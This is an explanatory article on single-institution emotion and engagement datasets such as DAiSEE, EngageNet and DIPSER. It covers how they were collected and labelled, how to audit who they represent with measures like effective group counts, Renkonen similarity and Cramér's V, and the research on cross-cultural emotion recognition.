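# Emotion and engagement datasets collected at one institution: who they represent, how to audit them, and what goes wrong elsewhere

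## How emotion and engagement datasets are made, and why students fill them

Affect recognition is the use of software to infer a person's emotion, mood or engagement from video, voice, body signals or software logs. Engagement is how involved a learner or speaker is in a task or interaction. Educational psychologists usually divide it into behaviour (taking part, paying attention), emotion (interest, enjoyment) and thought (mental effort). Online teaching is an obvious use for such software because nobody watches a student who plays a recorded lecture at home, while a teacher in a room can see yawns and frowns. A program that detected the student's attention drifting could offer a hint, slow the lecture down or suggest a break.

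Software that recognises emotion or engagement learns from recordings of people, very often a few dozen students at the researchers' own university. A single-institution dataset is one whose participants all came through one university, school or laboratory. How well a model trained on it works for anyone else depends on decisions the dataset's makers made long before training began.

### From recording to prediction

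Suppose a team at one university wants a webcam detector that flags students who have stopped following a recorded lecture. The team recruits 40 students from the university, sits each one at a laptop, plays a lecture and films their faces. It cuts the film into ten-second clips, and annotators mark each clip "engaged" or "disengaged". The team then trains a model on the clips of 30 students and tests it on the clips of the other ten.

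Real projects follow the same steps. For *DAiSEE*, Gupta, D'Cunha and colleagues (2016) used a webcam to film 112 enrolled students aged 18 to 30 as each watched two videos totalling 20 minutes. One video was educational and the other recreational, so that the recordings would capture both concentration and slackness. The researchers then cut the footage into 12,583 ten-second clips.

Labelling was far more complicated than filming. Ten crowd workers rated each clip on engagement, boredom, confusion and frustration, from very low to very high. Psychologists from the team's institute labelled 1,157 of the clips as a gold standard, and the team dropped every worker who agreed too little with them. It also dropped every clip with fewer than four ratings left, leaving 9,068 clips. An algorithm then merged the remaining ratings by alternately estimating each clip's most likely label and each worker's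 error rate. The merged labels matched the psychologists' on 70% of the gold-standard clips, so many of the labels used to score models on this dataset are open to dispute.

Other teams ask students to report their own engagement. In *EduGage*, Leng, Eyal and colleagues (2026) paused a video about once a minute and had each participant rate, from 1 to 5, how hard it had been to pay attention since the last pause. They note that this is one aspect of engagement, because a student can be absorbed in difficult material and still find it an effort to keep up. Researchers use "engagement" for both self-reports, which record what students noticed and were willing to say, and observers' labels, which record what a stranger can see in a face.

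Before training, the team has to divide the data. Gupta and colleagues put 60% in a training set, 20% in a validation set for tuning and 20% in a test set, with nobody in more than one set. Without this subject-independent split, a model can score well by recognising someone from the training set and repeating that person's usual label. *Do I Have Your Attention* (Singh, Hoque and colleagues, 2023) also splits its dataset, EngageNet, by person, with 90 of the 127 people used for training, 11 for validation and 26 for testing.

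Researchers reuse these datasets for years, so the people who answered a recruitment notice ten years ago still affect how researchers rank models today. *PriorNet* (2026) still uses the DAiSEE and EngageNet clips as benchmarks. *Vision Large Language Models Are Good Noise Handlers in Engagement Analysis* (2025) applies a much newer kind of model to EngageNet and two smaller collections, one of which covers 15 university students at an online lecture.

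### Why laboratories recruit their own students

Students fill these datasets mostly because university researchers can reach them easily. *Human Factors in Security Research* (2021), a review of a decade of studies in a neighbouring field, found that university students were the most popular participants for this reason. Only one of the reviewed papers was specifically about college students, while the others used them as stand-ins for other people. *REFLECTing SPERET* (2025) quotes an eye-tracking researcher who described the participants as "Mostly students volunteering because we know them." Verhoef and Fosch-Villaronga surveyed 26 emotion datasets in *Towards affective computing that works for everyone* (2023) and think this habit probably explains why the average participant is nearly always between 20 and 30. Researchers favour familiar populations at the national level too. According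 to *WEIRD FAccTs* (2023), 81.2% of papers at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, studied people from the country of the authors' own institute.

Cost also favors collecting data at one institution. Leng and colleagues paid $30 for a 90-minute visit, plus a $10 bonus for good quiz results, or at most $640 for 16 students. Anupkrishnan, Sayar and colleagues (2026), in *E3Sense*, gave each of 30 people from one campus a $20 gift card for wearing a sensor headset for an hour, $600 in all. These payments are small compared with the cost of staff to fit the sensors and run the sessions, and a second site would need its own staff and equipment.

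Consent is another reason to record at one institution, since researchers then need only one ethics committee and one set of forms. Faces are hard to anonymise when the recording is meant to capture their expressions. For *DIPSER*, Marquez-Carpintero, Suescun-Ferrandiz and colleagues (2025) removed other identifying details from their classroom recordings but had to leave the faces in. Every participant signed a consent form, and the ethics committee of the University of Alicante, where the recording took place, approved the study.

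Recruiting at more universities is hard, and it may not widen the sample much, since students at different research universities may well be similar. *Strategies for Collecting Multi-Institutional Data in Discipline-Based Education Research* (2026) notes that even studies at several universities often draw on places where the researchers already have contacts. Community colleges, two-year colleges and minority-serving institutions can be especially difficult to recruit.

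A student sample is appropriate when students are the target population, meaning the people on whom developers intend to use a model. Leng and colleagues set out to study college students who learn from recorded videos, so it made sense to film college students. But 13 of their 16 students studied computing, and Leng and colleagues say that their test on held-out learners measures performance only within this cohort, not among students at large.

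### What else a single site fixes

Concerns about campus samples usually focus on age and ethnicity, but collecting data at a single site also holds constant other factors that never appear in a demographics table.

The Alicante dataset's 54 participants came from three existing class groups, two of undergraduates in early childhood education and one of master's students. They sat in one classroom in the Faculty of Education. Every camera was the same Logitech model, and the team kept the desk cameras at a constant distance from the students. Two of the authors designed the class activities and also served as expert labellers. A model trained on these recordings could learn patterns specific to the room, the camera model, the lessons or those two authors' idea of attention, and no one could use this dataset alone to distinguish them from patterns that hold for students in general.

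Recruitment rules narrow the pool of participants further. Anupkrishnan and colleagues required fluent English and excluded anyone who needed eyeglasses, because lenses block the eye tracker's infrared cameras. Both rules make sense in a laboratory, but they would exclude a good part of the audience in a lecture hall.

Annotators' rating habits also affect the data. *Generalizable Engagement Estimation in Conversation via Domain Prompting and Parallel Attention* (2025) compares two datasets of recorded conversations. Engagement ratings rise and fall continuously in one, while in its Japanese counterpart they stay flat for long stretches and then jump. The paper attributes this difference to annotation style. A model tuned to one style would score worse on the other even if it detected the speakers' engagement equally well.

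Teams can loosen some of these constraints without leaving campus. Gupta and colleagues filmed in six kinds of places, including dormitory rooms and crowded laboratories, under three levels of lighting. Singh and colleagues let people use their own computers wherever they felt comfortable. Both teams call the result "in the wild", which is a fair description of the rooms but not a measure of how varied the participants were.

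### How data in use can differ from data in training

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) define it as any change in the joint distribution P(x, y), which is how often each combination of input x (here, the webcam data) and label y occurs. They name biased selection as one cause, and their example of an over-represented group is students at the researcher's own university.

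Suppose the 40 students sat in a bright laboratory, and the detector now runs on students in dim bedrooms with the laptop camera pointing up from their knees. A yawn still means the same thing, but the training clips contain few faces lit and filmed this way. This is called covariate shift because the distribution of inputs, P(x), has changed, while the probability of a label given the input, P(y|x), has not.

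The rate of disengagement can also change while disengagement itself looks the same. Paid volunteers who know they are on camera probably disengage less than students in the third hour of a compulsory course. When P(y) changes but P(x|y) does not, statisticians call it prior probability shift or label shift. Existing datasets differ widely in their rates of disengagement. Gupta and colleagues label 520 of 9,068 clips (about 6%) as low or very low engagement, while Singh and colleagues label about 30% as "barely engaged" or "not engaged". Some of that gap may come from the wording of the levels rather than from the students.

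The worst case is when the same behaviour means something different in a new setting. Students in the laboratory have only a screen in front of them, so one who looks down for ten seconds has probably stopped following. In a statistics course where everybody works through problems on paper, a student who looks down is doing the exercise, so P(y|x) has changed. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call this concept shift and rank it the hardest of the standard cases. Lee, Frenk and colleagues (2025) study software that predicts students' answers in *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models*. They explain that concept shift is so hard because P(y|x) is what such models estimate. Cultural differences in expression can also cause concept shift.

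A move to a new school will often bring more than one of these changes. Lee and colleagues note that an influx of new students or a new curriculum can alter the inputs, the label frequencies or both. Moreno-Torres and colleagues also list cases in which P(x) and P(y|x) change together, which they considered impossible to solve in 2012. Distinguishing between the changes helps in choosing a remedy. More varied lighting in the training clips may help in the bedrooms, but it will not help with the student who has the exercise sheet.

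### The scores

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is misleading when most of the data has the same label. Gupta and colleagues report 94.6% accuracy at distinguishing "engaged" clips from "not engaged" ones, but 94.3% of their clips are labeled "engaged", so a program that always answered "engaged" would do almost as well. Researchers therefore use other scores, and readers need to compare each one with what a useless model would score.

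In a hypothetical set of 100 clips, 20 show disengaged students. The webcam detector flags 25 clips, of which 15 show disengaged students and 10 are false alarms.

| Score | What it measures | In the example | Value without skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of disengaged clips that the detector flags | 15/20 = 0.75 | The share of all clips flagged, here 0.25 |
| False-positive rate | Share of engaged clips that the detector flags | 10/80 = 0.125 | The share of all clips flagged, here 0.25 |
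| Precision | Share of flagged clips that are disengaged | 15/25 = 0.60 | The share of disengaged clips in the data, here 0.20 |
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement beyond chance: (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) | (0.85 − 0.65) / 0.35 = 0.57 | 0 |
| AUROC, also written A′ | Probability that a random disengaged clip gets a higher disengagement score than a random engaged one | Needs the detector's raw scores | 0.5 |
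| Concordance correlation | Match between predicted and true ratings in direction, spread and level | Needs numerical ratings | 0 |
| Mean absolute error | Average distance between predicted and true rating | Needs numerical ratings | No fixed value; 0 is perfect |

For kappa, the observed agreement is 0.85 because the detector matches the labels on 15 disengaged and 70 engaged clips. The chance agreement, which two independent judges would reach at the same rates, is 0.20 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.65. The same formula measures agreement between annotators, and a weighted version for ordered levels counts distant disagreements more heavily than near ones. The three pairs of EngageNet annotators reached weighted kappas of 0.73 to 0.79.

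A change in label frequency hurts precision more directly than any other score. If the same detector, with its recall still at 0.75 and its false-positive rate at 0.125, is used in a course where only 5% of clips are disengaged, then among 800 clips it flags 30 of the 40 disengaged ones and 95 of the 760 engaged ones. Precision falls from 0.60 to 0.24, so about three in four alarms are false.

Concordance correlation suits ratings made continuously through a recording. It equals twice the covariance of the predictions and true ratings, divided by the sum of their variances and the squared difference between their means. If predictions follow the true ratings perfectly but are always one point too high, and both variances equal 1, the ordinary correlation is 1 but the concordance correlation is 2 / (1 + 1 + 1) = 0.67.

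Mean absolute error needs to be compared with a baseline from the same data. Leng and colleagues' best model was off by an average of 0.80 points on the five-point scale, against 1.05 for a baseline that used no sensors. The result also depends on how the errors are averaged. Anupkrishnan and colleagues collected 450 ratings coded 0 to 4, with 37, 57, 73, 169 and 114 at the successive levels. Guessing 3 every time gives an ordinary mean error of 412/450 = 0.92. Averaging the error within each level first, and then across the five levels, gives (3 + 2 + 1 + 0 + 1) / 5 = 1.40 for the same guess. This class-balanced error weights every level equally, so the many engaged ratings don't hide errors on the few disengaged ones. Anupkrishnan and colleagues report a class-balanced error of 1.04 for their best model and 1.32 for the constant guess, averaged over their test groups.

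### A narrow sample and an unfair model

Counting the participants is enough to establish that a sample is narrow, but only a test can establish that a model is unfair. A model is unfair if it goes wrong more often, or in a more damaging way, for some people than for others.

People tend to assume that a detector will work equally well for different groups if its training data represent them equally, and that it won't if the data come from a narrow sample. Both assumptions can be wrong. Verhoef and Fosch-Villaronga warn that balanced data do not guarantee balanced performance. They cite work on face recognition in which women's faces were on average more alike than men's, and in which controlling for features such as beards and make-up brought the results for the two sexes closer together. Equal numbers of men and women in the training set would not have removed those differences between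 faces. A sample of 40 computing students is narrow, but if history students also look away from the screen when they lose interest, a detector trained on that sample may serve both groups equally well.

With a narrow sample, researchers can't tell whether the detector works less well for some groups. If two of the ten test students are women, the detector's error rate for women is based on two people, and if none of the ten studies history, researchers can't calculate an error rate for history students.

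## Measuring who is in a dataset

Checking who is in a dataset requires no model and little mathematics. The auditor defines the target population and lists the attributes that could change how people express themselves or how a sensor records them. The auditor then counts the participants in each group and compares the counts with the target population. Getting the information about participants is usually the hard part, because many dataset papers leave it out.

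### From a target population to a table of people

"Students" is too vague a description of the target population. Suppose the university with the webcam detector wants to use it on everyone who takes its online courses. If enrolment records show that 55% of these students are under 26, 30% are 26 to 40 and 15% are over 40, the team can compare its 40 recruits with those figures. Without such records, the team should at least write down what it assumes about this population, because every later comparison depends on those assumptions.

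The attributes on the list should depend on what the software measures. Verhoef and Fosch-Villaronga review those that matter for faces and voices. Older people's faces have less muscle tone, more wrinkles and less eyebrow movement, which makes surprise and anger harder to detect. Depression and schizophrenia can flatten people's expressions without always dulling their feelings, and Parkinson's disease changes the melody of speech. In sign languages, facial expressions and posture can be part of the language, so a detector could misclassify grammar as emotion. An engagement audit should add whatever affects the recording or the task, such as skin tone, glasses, head coverings, first language and field of study.

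The table should count people rather than clips. Gupta and colleagues recorded 80 men and 32 women for DAiSEE, a ratio of 2.5 to 1. They report a ratio of 2.13 to 1 for the cleaned dataset, presumably because they were then counting clips and had discarded more of the men's, but the dataset still had only 32 women. Clip counts can also make a small sample look large. In *Fairness-Aware Multimodal Transformer Modeling for Real-Time Student Attention Estimation*, Fragkiadakis, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) cut the DIPSER classroom recordings into 108,033 overlapping ten-second windows. These come from 57 people, an average of about 1,900 windows each.

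Where there are enough participants, the table should also count them by combinations of attributes, such as gender and age. A dataset with 12 women and eight people over 30 may contain no women over 30.

### What emotion datasets report about their participants

The 26 datasets in Verhoef and Fosch-Villaronga's survey came out between 1998 and 2018 and cover speech, faces, body movement and physiological signals such as brain waves. The survey leaves out datasets scraped from the web, which come with no information about who the people are. Together the 26 contain 1,121 people. Half of the datasets have 27 participants or fewer, and two facial-expression datasets account for more than a third of all participants.

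Only 14 of the papers give a mean age. Thirteen of those means are between 20 and 30, and the other is 33. Seven papers give no information about age. People over 50 are scarce across the datasets. The dataset with the widest range covers ages 5 to 75, but only 2.8% of its participants are very young and only 5.5% are older.

Reporting on ethnicity is worse. Fourteen of the 26 papers don't mention it. Nine of the 11 facial-expression datasets include more than one ethnic group, compared with one of the other 15. Perhaps researchers who work with faces think of ethnicity because they can see it, but culture also affects how people express emotion, so the gap matters for voice and gesture too. The datasets with a published breakdown have especially few Black and Latino participants. Sex is the only attribute that nearly every paper reports, and most samples are close to evenly split.

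Most of the papers also don't report participants' health, and some of the researchers who did consider it used it to exclude people. One dataset of stress recordings from wearable sensors excluded pregnant women, heavy smokers and anyone with a mental disorder or a chronic or cardiovascular disease. For SEED, a set of brain-wave recordings from 15 people, the researchers gave candidates a personality questionnaire and excluded introverts and people with unstable moods, because the technology picked up their signals less well. A model will therefore probably perform better on SEED than it would on the general public, and a table of age and sex wouldn't show this.

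Verhoef and Fosch-Villaronga want a standard, possibly mandatory, way to document participants, and suggest that tests of these systems could follow the diversity guidelines used for clinical trials. Their survey stops at 2018, so it can't show whether reporting has improved since.

### Three engagement datasets compared

DAiSEE, EngageNet and DIPSER are newer or more specialised than the datasets in the survey, and they have some of the same gaps.

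| | DAiSEE | EngageNet | DIPSER |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 112 | 127 | 54 or 57, depending on the paper |
| Sex | 80 men, 32 women | 83 men, 44 women | 18 men, 39 women (software estimate) |
| Ages | 18 to 30 | 18 to 37 | Age bands from 13 to 44 (software estimate) |
| Who they are | Enrolled students | Not stated | Two undergraduate classes and one master's class |
| Place | Institution not named; authors in India | Institution not named; authors in India and Japan | University of Alicante, Spain |
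| Setting | Recorded videos, watched in dormitory rooms, a library, crowded laboratories and elsewhere | Recorded videos with questions, in computer laboratories, dormitory rooms and open spaces | Live lessons in one classroom |
| Ethnicity | "Asian" | Not reported | About 95% white (software estimate) |
| Also missing | Field of study, health, disability | Field of study, health, disability | Age, sex and ethnicity from records or self-report; health, disability |

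Even the number of people in DIPSER is uncertain. Marquez-Carpintero and colleagues list 54. Fragkiadakis and colleagues, who used the recordings to test a way of evening out a model's errors, count 57, in groups of 20, 21 and 16. Singh and colleagues asked EngageNet's participants for their age and biological sex, but their discussion of limitations covers only the imbalance between engagement labels, not the imbalance between participants.

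The age row of the table is the most worrying for the university in the example. Fifteen per cent of its online students are over 40, and neither DAiSEE nor EngageNet has any participants of that age. Comparing a model's results on two of these datasets can also prove little about the effect of any one demographic difference. Women make up 29% of DAiSEE and 68% of DIPSER, but the two datasets also differ in country, setting, cameras and labels.

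### The effective number of groups

A table is enough to judge one dataset, but comparing twenty is easier with a single figure for each. Ecologists already had several such figures for measuring species diversity. *Metrics for Dataset Demographic Bias* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2023) collects these measures, along with others from information theory, and sorts them by what they capture. Some measure representational bias, which here means unequal shares of demographic groups. Richness is the number of groups present, evenness is how equal their shares are, and dominance is the share of the largest group. Many of the measures turned out to be redundant when applied to 20 facial-expression datasets.

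One that they kept is the effective number of groups, which combines richness and evenness. If p is each group's share of the participants, it equals

exp(−Σ p ln p),

where the sum runs over all the groups. The sum with its minus sign is the Shannon entropy, a measure of how hard it is to guess which group a randomly chosen participant belongs to. The exponential turns it back into a number of groups. A dataset with only one group scores 1, and a dataset with four equal groups scores 4.

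DIPSER has 39 women and 18 men, or shares of 0.684 and 0.316. The terms of the entropy are 0.684 × 0.379 = 0.260 and 0.316 × 1.153 = 0.364, which add up to 0.624. The effective number of groups is exp(0.624) = 1.87, out of a possible 2. For ethnicity, a split of 95% to 5% gives an entropy of 0.199 and an effective number of 1.22. Dividing the entropy by the logarithm of the number of groups present gives a measure of evenness from 0 to 1. This is 0.90 for sex and 0.29 for ethnicity.

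A high score doesn't mean that a dataset is balanced. One with more than twice as many women as men scores 1.87 out of 2. The measure also ignores which group is in the majority, so DAiSEE, which is mostly male, scores 1.82, close to the score of DIPSER, which is mostly female.

The effective number of groups can depend more on how people are grouped than on who they are. Fragkiadakis and colleagues divide DIPSER's estimated ages into bands of 13 to 20, 21 to 22, 23 to 26 and 27 to 44, which hold 19, 15, 15 and 8 people and give an effective number of 3.84 out of 4. With four bands that suit the online courses better (up to 26, 27 to 44, 45 to 64, and 65 or over), the same 57 people fall into groups of 49, 8, 0 and 0, and the effective number drops to 1.50. An auditor should therefore set the bands from the target population before looking at the sample.

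### Similarity to the target population

The effective number treats equal shares as the ideal, which is often the wrong standard. Nobody needs a student dataset in which a quarter of the people are over 65. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2023), in *DSAP*, propose comparing a dataset with any reference the auditor chooses, including the real target population. They use the Renkonen similarity index, which also comes from ecology:

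R = 1 − ½ Σ |p − p′|,

where p is a group's share of the dataset and p′ its share of the reference. R is 1 when the shares are identical and 0 when the two have no group in common.

If all 40 of the university's recruits are under 26, their shares in the three age bands are 1, 0 and 0, compared with 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15 among the online students. The absolute differences are 0.45, 0.30 and 0.15. Half their sum is 0.45, so R = 1 − 0.45 = 0.55.

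DIPSER's sex distribution has a similarity of 0.82 to an equal split, 0.98 to a course in which 70% of the students are women, and 0.52 to one in which 20% are women. Because the score depends on the reference, it makes little sense to call the dataset balanced or biased without naming the reference.

Dominguez-Catena and colleagues also suggest using the index after a system is in service, to check whether its users have come to differ from the people in the training data. The university could do this each term using its enrolment records. However, R treats every pair of groups as equally different. Replacing students aged 25 with students aged 27 lowers R as much as replacing them with students aged 70, if each change moves the same number of people into another age band.

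A single group's representation can be measured as the ratio of its share of the dataset to its share of the target population. Women's ratio in DAiSEE, measured against a population that is half female, is 0.286 / 0.5 = 0.57. *WEIRD FAccTs* applies the same measure to countries in 128 papers from a leading conference on the fairness of AI. Americans made up 93.6% of the participants and are about 4% of the world's population, so their ratio is above 20. The study counts a dataset's participants again each time another paper reuses it. That seems right for DAiSEE too, because its 112 students have influenced far more models than the participants in a dataset used only by its creators.

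### When a label goes with a group

A model trained on equal numbers of women and men can still learn to treat them differently if annotators labelled most of the women "engaged" and most of the men "disengaged". Such a link between a group and a label is a label association, which Dominguez-Catena and colleagues call stereotypical bias. They measure it with Cramér's V, which is 0 when the labels are distributed the same way in every group and 1 when the association is as strong as possible.

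Take 100 women and 100 men, one label each, with 60 of the women and 40 of the men labelled "engaged". If sex and label were unrelated, each of the four combinations would have 50 people. Every actual count is 10 away from that, so the chi-squared statistic, which adds up the squared differences divided by the expected counts, is 4 × 10²/50 = 8. Then

V = √(χ² / (n × m)) = √(8 / (200 × 1)) = 0.2,

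where n is the number of people and m is one less than the number of groups or the number of labels, whichever is smaller.

Sample size matters a lot here. With ten women and ten men, of whom six and four are "engaged", V is again 0.2. If every person had an even chance of either label, a gap at least that large would turn up about half the time. With 100 of each and the same proportions, it would turn up less than one time in a hundred. Counting clips instead of people hides the problem, because 1,000 clips from 20 students are not 1,000 independent observations. One man who was disengaged in all his clips could produce most of the association. It is safer to calculate each person's share of "engaged" clips and then compare the groups.

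V doesn't reveal the cause either. The women may have been more interested, or the annotators may have taken smiles for interest.

AffectNet, a dataset of several hundred thousand face photographs found through internet searches and labelled by emotion, shows how strong such associations can be. According to software estimates, women make up about half of the people in its training photographs, but 60% of the happy faces and 28% of the angry ones. V for sex and emotion, calculated from the published counts, is 0.19, almost the same as in the example.

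### How bias in a dataset reaches a model

Unequal shares and label associations matter only if they change what a model does. In *Assessing Demographic Bias Transfer from Dataset to Model* (2022), Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar trained a model on each of several AffectNet subsets with different demographic make-ups to see how much bias remained in its predictions. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues ran a larger version of the experiment in *Biased Heritage* (2025).

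The researchers started from versions of AffectNet in which every emotion had equal numbers from each group. The groups were women and men in one set of experiments and five racial categories in the other. They then added bias in controlled steps while keeping the training set's size and mix of emotions constant. In the first experiment they changed one group's share equally across all emotions, which is purely representational bias. In the second they changed it only among the happy faces. In the third they raised it among the angry faces while lowering it among the sad ones, or the reverse. With 11 steps for sex and 11 for race, three experiments and three repetitions, they trained 198 models.

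Label association had a clearer effect on model bias than representational bias did. Across all the experiments, Cramér's V in the training data had a rank correlation above 0.53 with each of seven measures of model bias. The correlation reached 0.70 for the measure that compares how often the model predicts each emotion for each group. For measures of representational bias, the correlations were below 0.15 in absolute value.

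Part of that contrast comes from the design. Two of the three experiments altered label associations and changed the groups' overall shares only as a side effect, so they offered little chance to test whether overall shares predict model bias. In the first experiment alone, representational bias had a correlation of 0.83 with one measure of model bias, how far recognition of each group falls short of the best-recognised group. Unequal shares therefore do harm a model, though less than biased label associations did in these experiments. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues advise dataset makers to worry less about perfect demographic balance and more about emotions whose examples come mostly from one group. They also warn that current measures of model bias may miss some effects of unequal shares.

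In the third experiment, models were usually more biased when two emotions were skewed than when only happiness was, but V was higher for the datasets with skewed happy faces. Happiness is by far the largest category in AffectNet, so a skew there involves many more photographs. A low V therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will be fair.

Models trained on the biased datasets were also less accurate. The error rate rose by up to 5% when the training data had no women among the happy faces, or no women among the angry faces and no men among the sad ones. Fairness and accuracy worsened together, although many researchers expect improving fairness to reduce accuracy.

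It is uncertain how far this carries over to a dataset of 40 students. The experiments on race used nearly 15,000 photographs per training set, and those on sex used many more, almost all of different people. In a small engagement dataset, a minority group might be three people, and a model could learn those three faces. Associations between labels and groups may well be a bigger danger there. Few of DAiSEE's clips have a low engagement label, and if most of those show a few men, a model could learn to connect disengagement with being male.

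### Demographics guessed by software

Dominguez-Catena and colleagues had no records of who was in AffectNet, so they used FairFace, a program that estimates apparent sex and race from a photograph. They report that its accuracy across several datasets is at least 92.0% for sex and at least 75.4% for race. There is hardly any other way to label hundreds of thousands of photographs of strangers, and they use the estimates only to study trends in large groups.

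The same error rate does more damage in a small dataset. Suppose software with 92% accuracy sorts 39 women and 18 men. On average, it will label about 37 people as women and 20 as men, so the overall shares barely change. But about three of the 20 people labeled as men will be women, roughly one in six, and a model's error rate for men will include them. The problem can be much worse for a small ethnic minority, because even a few majority members mislabeled as belonging to the minority can outnumber its real members.

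Marquez-Carpintero and colleagues also used software to estimate age and ethnicity for DIPSER, citing privacy as the reason for not using official records. The software estimated that some of the university's students were 16, and the youngest age band in Fragkiadakis and colleagues' analysis starts at 13. Those ages are hard to believe for people training to be teachers. The ethnicity figures depend on how the software's estimates are processed. Marquez-Carpintero and colleagues' chart for one group shows 79.2% white and 12.5% Latino. Fragkiadakis and colleagues averaged the estimates over each person's frames and classed about 95% of the whole dataset as white. They then dropped ethnicity from their analysis because the other groups had so few people to compare.

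DIPSER's consent form could have asked participants for their age, sex and self-described ethnicity, and let them decline to answer. Privacy is a good reason to handle these answers carefully, but a weaker reason to withhold them from a dataset that already contains the participants' faces.

### Categories that do not travel

Even when researchers ask people directly, they must choose which categories to offer. Gupta and colleagues class an Indian student in DAiSEE as "Asian", while FairFace has separate categories for Indian, East Asian and Southeast Asian people. In a table comparing DIPSER with earlier datasets, Marquez-Carpintero and colleagues give the predominant ethnicity of both DAiSEE and EngageNet as "Malay". They label a Chinese dataset "Mongolian" and one recorded largely with students at a historically Black university in the United States "Ethiopian". They take these terms from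 a history of how skull shapes led to ethnic classification. They also label one dataset "Malay" although they describe its participants as Caucasian in the text.

Nobody could combine these figures into a meaningful total. The broad categories are also nearly useless within a country. If every participant in an Indian dataset is recorded as "Asian", the effective number of ethnic groups is 1, whether the students come from one city or from every part of India. An auditor would learn more from home region, first language and skin tone. A team that plans to use the model abroad should record these finer categories as well as a broad one that matches the other country's statistics.

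### Equal shares and representative samples

Descriptions of a dataset can become more flattering as other researchers reuse it. In *Human-in-the-Loop Annotation for Image-Based Engagement Estimation*, Subramanya, Watanabe and colleagues (2025) trained a model on DAiSEE and credited the dataset with "demographic balance". They wrote that its balanced distribution of gender across the training, validation and test sets supports models that work across diverse populations. Gupta and colleagues had kept the ratio of men to women the same in all three sets, but each set has far more men than women. Everyone in the dataset is an Asian student between 18 and 30.

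Equal numbers of women and men do not make a dataset representative. If 20% of the students in a course are women, an equal sample overrepresents them. It can still be the better sample to collect, because it allows a more precise estimate of the error rate for women. An equal test set of 50 people includes 25 women, instead of the ten it would include if it matched the course.

The team can correct the overall error rate afterwards by weighting each group's rate by its share of the course. If the detector is wrong on 10% of men's clips and 20% of women's, the average over equal groups is 15%. For a course that is 80% men and 20% women, the expected error rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 20% = 12%. Weighting only works for groups that the dataset contains, so it can't give an error rate for students over 40 if the oldest participant is 30.

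## Checking whether the labels mean the same thing for everyone

An error rate measures how often a model disagrees with its labels, so it can't reveal a mistake in the labels. If annotators mark every student who looks down as disengaged, a model that does the same will get a perfect score, even in the statistics course, where students look down to work on paper. An auditor therefore has to check the labels separately, ideally before anyone trains a model on them.

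### Where labels come from

Researchers can label a recording by what they meant the material to evoke, by what the participant reports, or by what observers think they see. Each method can work well in one population and fail in another.

Labelling by intention takes the least effort. A team shows people a lecture meant to bore them and labels the recordings "bored". Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a review of research on six common emotions, point out that this assumes participants react as intended. An electric shock might irritate people or make them curious instead of frightening them. Similarly, a lecture on basic programming might bore computing students but absorb nursing students who have never written code. The "bored" label would be wrong for most of the nursing students, whatever their faces looked like.

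Self-reports get closer to what a person feels, but some people find it hard to put feelings into words, a trait psychologists call alexithymia. Moving to a new population adds other problems. The nearest word for "frustrated" may be stronger in another language, students who expect their teacher to see the answers may not admit to boredom, and children may need different categories.

Observers' labels record what strangers agree on. Barrett and colleagues note that researchers often call this agreement accuracy, although it is only a consensus. What observers agree on also depends on how much they can see. Zhao, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Aware Academic Emotion Dataset and Benchmark*, filmed about 140 students in classrooms, libraries, laboratories and dormitories. One student seems to be studying when the frame shows only her face and upper body, but the full picture shows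 her using her phone. Including the surroundings improved their model's accuracy on distracted students by 19%. Observers from another country might see the whole room and still not know, for example, whether students there normally stay silent when they are confused.

Body sensors can't establish whether a label means the same thing for everyone. In anger, skin conductance may rise, fall or stay the same, and it also rises in other emotions. Barrett and colleagues found no bodily or brain measure that reliably identifies an emotion. Researchers looking for such a measure still need somebody's judgement about when the participant was angry.

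### The dispute over facial expressions

Whether observers' labels carry over to another population depends partly on whether people everywhere make and read facial expressions the same way. The psychologist Paul Ekman proposed that six basic emotions (happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise) each have an expression common to all cultures, and many emotion datasets use his categories. When Western raters match photographs of posed faces to a list of emotion words, they choose the expected word about 85% of the time, but raters in Eastern cultures do so less often.

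*On the universality and cultural specificity of emotion recognition* (Elfenbein and Ambady, 2002) combined the results of 97 studies. Raters in every culture recognised emotions at better than chance, but they did better with people from their own national, ethnic or regional group. This in-group advantage averaged 9% and was smaller between groups with more contact. Members of majority groups judged minorities' emotions less accurately than minorities judged theirs, so labels for minority participants may be less accurate at a university whose annotators mostly belong to the majority. *Cross-Cultural Emotion Recognition and In-Group Advantage in Vocal Expression* (Laukka and Elfenbein) also found above-chance recognition and an in-group advantage in 37 studies of voices.

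The in-group advantage could come from prejudice or from real differences in how groups express emotion. Elfenbein, Mandal and colleagues (2004) tested this in *Hemifacial differences in the in-group advantage in emotion recognition*, using faces composed of only the left or only the right half of a photograph. Prejudice against a person's ethnic group should affect both versions about equally, but raters from the United States, India and Japan had a larger in-group advantage with the left-sided faces. At least part of the advantage therefore seems to come from differences in expression.

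The in-group advantage doesn't always appear. In *Testing the Ingroup Advantage in Emotion Perception*, Cong, Yurdum and colleagues (2025) had 762 Dutch and 738 Chinese adults judge videos of people from both countries. With posed expressions, the Dutch raters scored about five percentage points higher than the Chinese raters on Dutch faces and two points higher on Chinese faces. Both groups found the Chinese faces easier, so a study with only Chinese raters would have seemed to show an in-group advantage.

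Rachael Jack and colleagues studied what people in different cultures expect an emotion to look like. As *Revealing the information contents of memory within the stimulus information representation framework* describes, participants watched 1.25-second animations of a face that combined random movements from a set of 42, and chose the emotion they saw. The movements that went with each choice showed how participants pictured that emotion. According to *Representations of facial expressions since Darwin*, the 15 European participants associated each of the six emotions with a distinct set of movements, while the 15 Chinese participants' sets overlapped. The Europeans relied more on the mouth and the Chinese more on the eyes. In *Universality of facial expressions of emotion challenged*, Bownds (2012) quotes Jack and colleagues as writing that their data refuted the universality hypothesis.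 Thirty people is a small sample for such a broad conclusion, and the experiment measured the expressions participants expected to see, which may differ from the ones they make.

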